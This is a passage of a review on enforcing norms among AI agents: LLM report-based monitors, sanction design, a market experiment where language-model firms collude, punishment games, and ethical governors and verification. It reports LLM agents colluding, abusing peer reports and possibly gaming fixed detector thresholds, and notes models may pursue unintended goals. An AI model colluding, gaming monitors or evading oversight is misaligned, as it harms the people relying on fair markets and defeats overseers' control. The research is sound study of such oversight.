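| | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
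| | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

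EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other mechanism. In all five, the prompt pointed the bad agents towards removing rivals, and Backfire soon removes agents that file many false reports. But Backfire also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72 with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, which is worse than removing agents at random. An authority that expects open abuse might choose Backfire, but one that does not know what kind of agents it will face has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

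EscRepVote also required the verifier to process less text than Checked did in 8 of the 12 settings. In the most demanding setting, it required 71% more.

Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. In a separate test of the penalty factor, the researchers ran EscRepVote again with *k* = 3 but only four seeds. It scored 3.40 with fine-tuned agents on social media, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment, and 3.13 with agents told to win in the chatbot environment, compared with 3.93. Several of its leads over the runner-up are smaller than these gaps, so the evidence for its consistency across settings is stronger than the evidence for its rank in any one setting.

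The scores also do not measure what share of the removed agents were violators, which depends on the base rate, as with the flagged catches. If a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, and half of the population are violators, then 75% of removals are correct. If only a tenth are violators, the figure is 25%. Operators of most real platforms presumably hope to be closer to the second case than to the even split in these simulations.

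Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that real agents do not divide neatly into good and bad. They did not test whether a sophisticated agent could deceive the verifier directly. Their mathematical analysis of laundering covers only a single agent with a fixed habit of false reporting, so a group that coordinates its reports, or an agent that adapts to its current reputation, might still defeat EscRepVote.

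Voluntary reports may also leave many breaches undetected. In early trials of the chatbot environment, agents concentrated on their answers and rarely reported even obvious violations, so the researchers added a reminder to every agent's instructions. They suggest that future systems could require agents to review a randomly chosen peer occasionally, or give a small bonus for accurate reports, though either change could give agents new ways to cheat. Removal was the only penalty in the experiments, and the researchers leave open whether a milder response to a doubtful report, such as a temporary suspension, would do less harm to compliant agents.

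## Penalising breaches

Once the monitor flags a breach, the authority must decide how to respond. Removal, the only penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, is drastic. A warning or a small fine does less damage if the monitor was wrong, but may not stop an agent that profits from breaking the rule.

### Kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser et al., 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to the breach of a norm, or to compliance with it, intended mainly to promote compliance. Rewards therefore count as sanctions too. The paper's running example is an electricity market in which customers buy power through a broker. When the energy provider fails to deliver, the regulator can fine the provider 1–5% of its monthly profit, or bar the broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.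 Customers can sue the broker, tell others that it is unreliable, or switch to another broker.

These reactions differ in what they cost the target and in who applies them. On the lake, the main options would be as follows.

| What the target loses | Applied by the authority | Applied by other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Money or goods | A fine | A demand for compensation |
| Reputation | A public list of boats in breach | Warnings to other owners about the boat |
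| Access | Suspension from the lake | Refusal to trade quotas with the boat |

A loss of reputation penalises an agent indirectly. It harms the agent only later, when others use its record to decide whether to deal with it. Nardin and colleagues distinguish an agent's image, what another agent believes about it from direct experience, from its reputation, which many agents share. Reputation spreads to agents the offender has never met, but it depends on reports that no agent has a built-in reason to make honestly.

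Exclusion fails against an agent that the others cannot do without. In the electricity example, the broker cannot drop the energy provider because no other company in the region can supply enough power. Likewise, if the lake authority suspended the hospital's boat, the patients would be left without fish.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a breach gains an owner *D* credits. The monitor flags a breach with probability *p* and wrongly flags a compliant agent with probability *q*, and the authority fines every flagged agent *S* credits. If the owner earns *C* by complying before any fine, its expected earnings are

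- C − qS if it complies
- C + D − pS if it breaks the norm.

Compliance pays at least as well when C − qS ≥ C + D − pS, which simplifies to

(p − q)S ≥ D.

On the lake, a breach gains 10 credits. With the monitor from the previous section, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, so the fine must be at least 10 / 0.75, or about 13.3 credits. If *p* falls to 0.3, the fine must be at least 10 / 0.25, or 40 credits.

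A fine of 40 credits cannot deter an agent that holds only 25. Even if the authority takes everything the agent has, a breach raises its expected fines by only 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 credits, which is less than the 10 it gains. The authority would have to raise *p* to 0.45 for a 25-credit fine to be enough. It could also use a suspension, which can deter an agent with no money. Each round away from the lake costs an owner 10 credits of lawful income, so four rounds are equivalent to a 40-credit fine, but only if the owner intends to keep fishing for that long.

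Raising the fine to make up for a poor monitor also hurts honest owners, who lose *qS* credits a round on average. With a fine of 13.3 they lose 0.67 credits, but with a fine of 40 they lose 2, a fifth of their income. If *p* is no higher than *q*, no fine deters breaches, because breaking the norm does not make a penalty any more likely.

The formula gives the fine for one size of breach. A boat with room for 30 extra tonnes would gain 30 credits and risk the same 13.3-credit fine as a boat that takes 10 extra, so an owner who has decided to cheat gains most by filling the hold. A fine per excess tonne removes this incentive. Ignoring false flags, the rate must be at least 1/*p*, which is 1.25 credits per tonne when *p* is 0.8.

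A bonus for every boat the monitor does not flag would give owners the same incentive as an equal fine. But four compliant boats would collect about 51 credits a round in bonuses, more than the 40 credits their fish are worth.

### Breaking the norm and paying

With a flat fine of 13.3 credits, a breach raises an owner's expected fines by 10 credits. The hospital's agent can sell 5 extra tonnes for 5 credits, so it has no commercial reason to exceed the limit. But if the patients need the fish so badly that each extra tonne is worth more than 2 credits to the hospital, its best choice is to land 15 tonnes and risk the fine.

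A penalty has an advantage over a gate that closes at 10 tonnes. The authority does not have to foresee the emergency or check a certificate, because the hospital has a reason to break the norm only when its need is great.

However, the fine does not put any fish back, so the stock is still harmed unless the other boats catch less. The authority could allow for such a breach by holding every boat to 8⅓ tonnes in every round, but this would cost each owner 1⅔ credits even when the hospital needed nothing extra. A fine also favours agents who are willing to pay, and they are not always the ones in need. A boat whose customers pay 3 credits a tonne for a banquet has as good a reason to break the norm as the hospital, while a hospital with no money may be unable to risk the fine. Letting agents break the norm and pay is therefore an advantage only where the system can absorb the extra breaches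 and the agents have similar means.

Another solution is to excuse some breaches. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language for norms so that each sanction can have its own condition, separate from the norm's. In one sample rule, an agent that fails to meet an obligation is fined only if it is not in an emergency. With a similar rule on the lake, a 15-tonne catch would still count as a breach, but the hospital would pay nothing during a shortage. Somebody would again have to check that the shortage was real.

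Other agents can still penalise a breach that has been officially excused. Nardin and colleagues describe three neighbours who agree to sell their solar power together. One of them has to pull out because his mother has had a heart attack, and he finds a replacement. The other two may accept that he was justified and still decide not to include him next time.

### A simulated market with warnings and fines

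The deterrence condition assumes that agents respond to expected costs. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do so in a simulated market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm and decided every round how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product fell as the firms' combined output rose. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. Each model had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models could see recent prices, outputs and profits, and keep notes, but could not message each other.

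Earlier work by Lin and colleagues had found that language models in such a market tend to divide it between them. Each firm concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply and leaves the other product to its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** The models received only the instructions about the market.
- **A written prohibition.** The prompt also forbade collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It mentioned possible monitoring and regulatory scrutiny, but no penalty followed a breach.
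- **A public ladder of sanctions.** A firm could move from good standing to a warning, then to fines, then to suspension, and could recover its standing by changing its behaviour.

A warning cost nothing. Fines started at 35% of the firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired with time. A firm that improved for two consecutive rounds could earn a credit to reduce its fine by one level.

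Ordinary software, without a language model, looked for four signs of collusion: simultaneous changes in output in the same direction, outputs that stayed unusually similar, concentration of a product in one firm, and specialisation by a firm in one product. A public file listed every sanction and the steps between them, and the software could take only those steps. Each round, the prompt gave both firms' current status and advice on how to recover.

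The researchers used six pairings of models, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. They ran each pairing 15 times per condition, which gives 90 runs per condition. They then graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The grades depend on two measures:

- **Concentration** is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it.
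- **Specialisation** is the standard deviation of a firm's outputs of the two products, divided by their mean.

Both measures are relative to the competitive equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. For example, a run is severe if concentration is more than 80% above its level in that equilibrium.

| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder of sanctions |
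|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ladder greatly reduced collusion by these measures, but the threat of penalties alone was not enough. Across the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It acted in all but nine runs. It also rejected 244 suspension requests because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them. The average of almost five fines per run suggests that the models often needed repeated penalties before they changed their behaviour, or that some never changed it.

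The results for each pairing show how unreliable the written prohibition was.

| Models | Mean tier with no rules | Change with the written prohibition | Change with the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |
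| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |

GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it, while Grok-4 Fast colluded less. With 15 runs per pairing in each condition and a spread of about one tier between runs, either change could be partly due to chance. The pooled difference of 0.08 tiers is little evidence that the prohibition helped overall. The ladder, by contrast, produced the lowest mean tier in all six pairings. A permutation test that treats each pairing as a single observation gives *p* = 0.031, the smallest value a two-sided test can give with six pairings.

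The failure of the prohibition is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that stating the rules in a seller's prompt did not reduce breaches. But both results come from particular wordings. In the market experiment, the prompt containing the prohibition also included an instruction to maximise profit, and the notice itself repeated that aim. A prompt that explicitly ranked the prohibition above profit might have worked better.

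### Did the fines do the work?

The fines were probably large enough to deter collusion if the models expected to pay them. In Lin and colleagues' version of the market, the price of a product is $100 minus half the total output. Each firm earns about $1,444 a round in the competitive equilibrium and $1,800 if the two divide the market perfectly and charge monopoly prices. Collusion therefore earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least about 20% of rounds.

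Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give their own deterrence condition, pS ≥ D, which leaves out wrongful fines. For the lake, this gives a fine of 12.5 credits instead of 13.3. But if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of compliant catches, an agent would still gain about 0.6 credits by breaking the norm.

The notices contained guidance as well as fines, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. They advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which is the behaviour that lowers the collusion tier. The written prohibition also banned specialisation, but it came with no feedback each round on whether a firm was complying. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the penalties from that of the feedback.

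The detector and the grades also rely on the same measures, concentration and specialisation. A firm could satisfy both by making some of each product while keeping its total output low and prices high. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They had also chosen the fines and other settings in trial runs, partly because they reduced severe market division. The final 90 runs were new, so that selection does not fully explain the result, but the ladder was well adapted to the test.

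The grades are also an imperfect guide to harm. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the models in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on an uneven split of about 80 to 5. If each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, the total supply of each product is 85 units at a price of $57.50, compared with 73⅓ units at $63.33 in the competitive equilibrium. Buyers would pay less under this division, even though the firms' specialisation would put it in the severe tier. Profits fell under the ladder, but this doesn't show whether buyers gained, because the fall may reflect fines as well as lower prices.

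With only two firms, it is also fairly easy to work out who is involved, although concentration depends on both of them. If one firm stops making product B, the other becomes its only supplier without changing anything itself. In a market of 20 firms, the authority would also have to find out which ones were coordinating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose testing larger markets and firms that can communicate.

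In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for penalties. They argue that capable models may acquire goals their developers did not intend and treat instructions as non-binding. They therefore propose adding monitoring, rewards and sanctions that make compliance the agent's best option. Ghoroghi's objection to sanctions applies here too, since a model that secretly pursues another goal may not be deterred by losing profits. The market experiment cannot test this case, because every prompt told the model to maximise profit.

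### Agents that choose the sanction

The market's public file set the response to each breach in advance. Yan and colleagues instead let agents decide which sanction fits the situation. They build on a model by Nardin and colleagues that divides sanctioning into five tasks: detecting relevant behaviour, evaluating it and choosing a sanction, applying the sanction, checking whether it worked, and revising the rules. Different agents can take on different tasks.

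Enforcers can also be subject to norms that penalise them for failing to act. In Yan and colleagues' sample program, an agent called Bob has two seconds to fine another agent. If he fails, the program records that he should be removed from the system, but some other component has to remove him.

Yan and colleagues apply their method to a model of a plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yogurt. One agent controls a valve, and another manages the filling station. If the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the station agent tells it to adjust its estimate of the flow. After three consecutive failures, the station agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five consecutive failures, an agent in charge of the whole plant can stop sending orders to a station and ask a person to repair it.

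Most of these sanctions are not meant to deter. A clogged valve gains nothing from underfilling a bottle, so the deterrence condition does not apply, and the sanction is better judged by whether the next bottle contains the right amount. The researchers provide working code but no measurements of the plant's performance. They also leave out checking whether sanctions worked and revising the rules, so the agents could keep applying a sanction that has no effect.

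### Sanctions by peers

If there is no authority, or it has too few inspectors, agents may have to punish each other. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a boycott in a simulation where five learning agents gathered apples. A rule forbade them to collect more than three apples at a time, because taking too many killed the tree. Four agents always complied, and one took up to five.

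The researchers trained the compliant agents to maximise their own harvest minus *B* times the offender's. The larger *B* is, the more of its own harvest a compliant agent will give up to keep apples from the offender. When all five agents complied, they collected an average of 984.7 apples each.

| Strength of the boycott (*B*) | Offender's apples | Apples per compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 1,063.3 | 976.0 |
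| 0.5 | 1,013.9 | 963.8 |
| 1 | 891.7 | 949.5 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | 948.6 |
| 2 | 818.0 | 909.9 |

Breaking the rule stopped benefiting the offender somewhere between *B* = 0.5 and *B* = 1. At *B* = 1, the four compliant agents lost a total of 106 apples to the boycott, and the offender lost 172. At *B* = 2, the compliant agents lost 264 and the offender lost 245, so the boycott harmed the group more than the offender.

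In a larger version, eight agents always complied, and the researchers compared the payoffs of two others that could comply or break the rule. A boycott with *B* = 2 strongly deterred either of the two from breaking the rule alone, since an agent that did so collected 481.0 apples, compared with 728.1 if both complied. The deterrent was very weak when the other agent was already breaking the rule, because joining it yielded 677.8 apples and complying yielded 683.1.

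Sun and colleagues built the boycott into the compliant agents, and in these two experiments the detector made no mistakes. In an open system, each owner could leave the boycott to the others and keep its own harvest. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) makes the general point that the means of punishment are also a public good, like a forest or a grazing field, so agents are tempted to benefit from them without contributing. It adds that even if every cooperative agent is willing to punish, punishment is likely to fail when it costs more than the fines it imposes.

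*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models would pay to punish. Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. If all seven belong to the same group, each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the contributor.

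Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4, so the others can deter it by spending six tokens on punishment, but each of them would prefer somebody else to spend them.

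The table gives selected results alongside figures from an earlier experiment on people by Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
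| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | not given | 1.66 | not given |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o had the highest payoff of the models and used almost no punishment. The high-effort version of o3-mini had the models' highest ratio of punishments to rewards. It averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is probably part of the reason, because each punishment destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's.

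Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less well than others. The results for o1-mini support this, but o3-mini's mean contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased, so reasoning alone does not explain the differences. The models predate mid-2025, so the experiment is better evidence that models vary widely than of how current ones would behave.

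An authority can pay an enforcer instead of relying on volunteers, but fines are a poor way to fund one. If all four boats on the lake comply, the only fines are wrongful ones, which bring in about 2.7 credits a round. An inspector who depended on fines would have a reason to flag honest boats. A 10% levy on lawful landings would raise 4 credits a round, however many breaches the inspector reported.

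## Building the rules into each agent

A designer who controls an agent's code can make the agent check its own plans before it acts. The lake authority then needs no inspector for that agent, and the check can use information that the authority lacks, such as how much fish the hospital has left. Some designs compare each action with a list of prohibitions, others simulate its consequences, and others rank plans by ethical principles. All these designs depend on owners installing the check and leaving it in place.

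### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known early design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues built for armed robots in the late 2000s. They named it after the device that kept Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it works as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes lethal force against a target.
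2. The governor turns data from sensors and other sources into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It retrieves the constraints in force. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission, while others come from the rules of engagement for one mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions and vetoes the action if it would violate any of them.
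5. It checks the obligations and vetoes the action unless at least one of them requires lethal force in this situation.
6. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that does the least harm to bystanders. If every combination breaks a prohibition or does more harm than the target's military importance justifies, it vetoes the action.
7. If the action passes, the robot may fire. After a veto, the governor reports which constraint was responsible, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

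Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked an attack because one of its constraints protects cultural property. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a firing position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

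The demonstrations show that software can apply such rules step by step, but they are not evidence of how it would perform in a war, because Arkin's team invented the weapon data and the table of acceptable harm. The team also assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately. If the sensors misidentify a hospital as a barracks, the governor can approve a forbidden attack even if its logic is correct. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) noted that most work on ethical machines until then, including Arkin's, was theoretical or based on simulations.

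On the lake, a governor of this kind would stop the hospital's boat at 10 tonnes. The boat may have an obligation to deliver 15, but the governor checks prohibitions first and no obligation can override them. The designer could write the exception for shortages into the prohibition, or replace the yes-or-no test with a comparison of outcomes.

### Simulating the consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, use a simulator called a "consequence engine" to predict and compare the outcomes of each available action for the robot and others nearby. In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The engine scores danger as 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

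| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, and the collision keeps the human out of the hole. A fixed ban on collisions would have prevented the rescue.

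The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide, and other e-pucks that could not detect it stood in for the humans. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions up to 10 seconds ahead. With one "human", the robot succeeded in every run by driving into the other robot's path, so that the other robot's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole.

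With two "humans" at equal distances from the hole, the robot rescued one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) explains that the robot sometimes started towards one, switched to the other, and lost the time it needed to save either. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should decide what that rule should be. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another would probably have prevented many of these failures without the team having to decide whose life matters more.

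The trials also made prediction easy. The "humans" drove straight at the hole, cameras tracked every robot, and the researchers had programmed the hole's position into the simulator. A later version on humanoid Nao robots evaluated only a sample of the possible actions, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Prediction would be harder for a consequence engine on a fishing boat. It might approve a catch of 15 tonnes because it predicts that the other three boats will take 8⅓ tonnes each, but if they took 10 each, the stock would not recover.

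### Ranking plans by ethical principles

Many software agents explicitly store their beliefs (what they take to be true), desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have committed to). A designer can add ethical principles to such an agent and have it rank its plans by which principles each plan would violate.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's principles, from most to least important, are to avoid harm to people, animals, itself and property. It prefers plans with the fewest and least serious violations, so it chooses an empty field if there is one. Its next choice is an empty road or a field with power lines, where landing risks damaging property. It lands in a field with people in it only if there is nowhere else.

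Suppose the designer of the hospital's boat ranks three principles: feed the patients, keep the total catch within 40 tonnes, and keep the boat's own catch within 10 tonnes. During a shortage, the agent takes 15 tonnes, which a fixed cap would prevent. But the stock recovers only if the other agents keep to the companion norm of 8⅓ tonnes each. If the first two principles were reversed, the hospital's agent would take only what the others left of the 40 tonnes, which might be 10 tonnes. In either case, the ranking determines which principle takes priority, but the agents can satisfy both only by coordinating.

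### What a proof covers

Model checking is one way to check an agent against explicit principles. A model checker explores every possible execution of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could handle. Their version adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From these it keeps the ones that are best for the robot, then picks the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

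The researchers placed a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human in danger. It did prove the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, the robot never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

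In a separate calculation for the same program, one of the humans fell about 72% of the time. The proof is still correct because it covers only cases with a safe path. Describing the robot as "verified to rescue humans" without stating this condition would be very misleading.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The checker proved that the engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action.

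This establishes that the engine chooses the least bad option according to its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. If the simulator leaves out a hole, the engine may send someone into it without contradicting the theorem. Dennis and colleagues describe an earlier proof about autonomous vehicles with the same limitation. It shows that the agent never carries out a plan that it *knows* to be unethical if it has an ethical alternative. If the scales on all four boats on the lake showed 10 tonnes when each hold contained 12, the verified agents would each stop at what they believed to be the limit, and the lake would lose 48 tonnes.

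The engine also evaluates one action at a time, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. A guard that looks too few steps ahead fails in the same way. Dennis and colleagues add that their engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, and that people must set its priorities beforehand.

### The house that would not evacuate

The priorities themselves can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. *Specifying Agent Ethics* gives the example of a smart home that followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. A fire broke out at night, and people could find their way out only if the lights were on. The designers had assigned a value of +10 to people being safe and −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity. The software ruled out turning on the lights because that would have been using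 a harm as a means to the escape, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

The program applied the principle correctly, and the designers thought their description of the house was straightforward, but they had not noticed what the principle and the description implied together. One repair they now favour is to treat the electricity as a side effect of the lights, with no part in the escape. The paper concludes that stakeholder approval is not enough, since many people, particularly those untrained in how such systems reason, might have missed the problem too.

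A designer can look for such mistakes by verifying specific scenarios as well as the general ranking. For the smart home, the designer would check that the house always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes another check, the "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Both methods can cover only situations that somebody thinks of.

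Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn or for open systems, and therefore has agents check themselves as they run. The designer specifies the events that trigger a check, a property that should hold over some period, and a countermeasure if it does not. For instance, an agent running a fishing boat could check, each time it lands fish, that its total catch for the round is at most 10 tonnes. If the total is higher, the agent reports the excess and catches that much less in the next round.

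Agents built on language models are harder to verify because they usually lack a list of beliefs and ranked plans that a model checker can search. *Specifying Agent Ethics* says that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current capabilities, which leaves testing as the alternative. It suggests a hybrid in which an agent learns its users' values, stores them as an explicit ranking and checks that ranking against standard scenarios. A rule written in the prompt does not replace this check, since adding one did not reduce breaches in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

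### Agents that judge each other

In the designs described so far, an agent examines only its own conduct. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure for judging behaviour that agents can also apply to others. This procedure is the basis of Ethicaa, whose agents have their own values and ranked principles.

The procedure separates a theory of the good, which covers values and moral rules, from a theory of the right, which determines what to do in light of them. One example of a principle of the right, given in *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, 2016), is that an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* extends the model to cooperation. Each agent uses its judgements to build an image of how ethically another agent behaves, and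 these images guide whom it cooperates with.

Suppose each agent on the lake lends quota only to boats whose landings it has judged right at least 80% of the time. Over ten rounds, the hospital's boat takes 15 tonnes in three certified shortages. An agent that ranks the patients above the catch limit approves of all ten landings and lends. An agent that has no rule about patients, or has one but never heard about the shortages, approves of only seven and refuses. The hospital's boat could therefore lose access to extra quota for following its own principles.

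Mutual judgement therefore supports an authority's norms only if the agents share those norms and the relevant facts. The lake authority could help by publishing its ranking of norms and every shortage certificate. Cointe and colleagues applied their model to agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' ethical preferences. The Ethicaa team's example scenarios can show that the procedure runs, but not that agents break fewer norms when they judge each other.

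### Weighing the values of everyone affected

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach to other agents' interests. It is a framework for personal agents that know the applicable norms but may break one when it conflicts with another norm or with people's values. In the running example, an app shares its user's location. Frank visits Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to tell his mother, Grace, where he is, and he enjoys the attention he gets from sharing his location publicly. Harold values his privacy and has forbidden Frank to reveal his location to the public.

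For each option, Frank's agent calculates how far every value of every person falls short of the best available result, and weights each shortfall by how much that person cares about the value. *S* is the sum of the weighted shortfalls and *R* is the largest of them. The agent combines the two in a score,

Q = k × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − k) × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

and the option with the lowest *Q* ranks first. The constant *k* sets the balance between the total and the worst individual loss. With *k* = 0.5, the results for Times Square are:

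| Share the location with | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6.0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5.0 | 2 | 0.17 |

An agent that looked only at the total would share the location with everyone. But telling only Grace has the best combined score, because both other options sacrifice Harold's privacy, the value with the highest weight.

To test the framework, the researchers surveyed 58 university students about their attitudes to privacy and used the answers to create 580 simulated agents. The agents moved between eight places for 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran each setting three times. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. The table gives the results for a society with mixed attitudes. Higher numbers are better in every column. Fairness is the reciprocal of the gap between the best and worst experiences over a period.

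| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the majority's preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| Follow the user's own preference | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

Elessar improved the worst experience much more than the mean. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, the majority strategy had a slightly higher mean (1.387 against 1.383), but the worst experience was still better under Elessar.

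The comparison somewhat favours Elessar, because its formula aims for a high total and a small worst loss, and the researchers measured much the same things. They also chose the numerical values of people's experiences themselves. More importantly for enforcement, none of the strategies involves agents that lie about their preferences. On the lake, an owner could claim that every tonne matters enormously to him, and honest agents using this method would leave him more fish. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest that such systems need additional mechanisms, including sanctions.

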